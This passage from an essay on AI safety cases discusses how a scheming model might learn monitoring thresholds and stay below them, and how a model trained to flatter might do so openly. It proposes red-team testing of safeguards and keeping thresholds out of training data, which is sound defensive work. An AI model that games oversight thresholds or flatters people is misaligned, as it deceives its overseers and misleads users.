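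A deeper objection is that safety engineering is a poor analogy for this problem, because no part of an aircraft or reactor tries to pass an inspection. A scheming model would be more like a dishonest employee who knows how the auditors work. Safety cases are also controversial within safety engineering. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases give false assurance and that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

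This criticism is partly right. A measured rate of bad behaviour means little if the model chooses when to behave badly, and a model that learned the thresholds might stay just below them. For concealed behaviour, the developer should give less weight to how often it observes misbehaviour and more to whether people actively trying to defeat the safeguards can do so. If an outside team's best attack gets past the monitoring, the case should reopen even if the model has never tried that attack.

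But not every misaligned model tries to hide its misalignment. A model that flatters people because its training rewarded flattery may make no attempt to conceal it, and ordinary measurement can find it. Even if a model is like a dishonest employee, its developer still needs triggers, just as a bank that suspects its staff might steal has to decide which discrepancies should start an investigation. The bank might keep some of its checks secret from staff. A developer could similarly keep its exact thresholds out of the text on which it trains its models, and lodge them before release with a regulator, where outsiders could inspect them in confidence.
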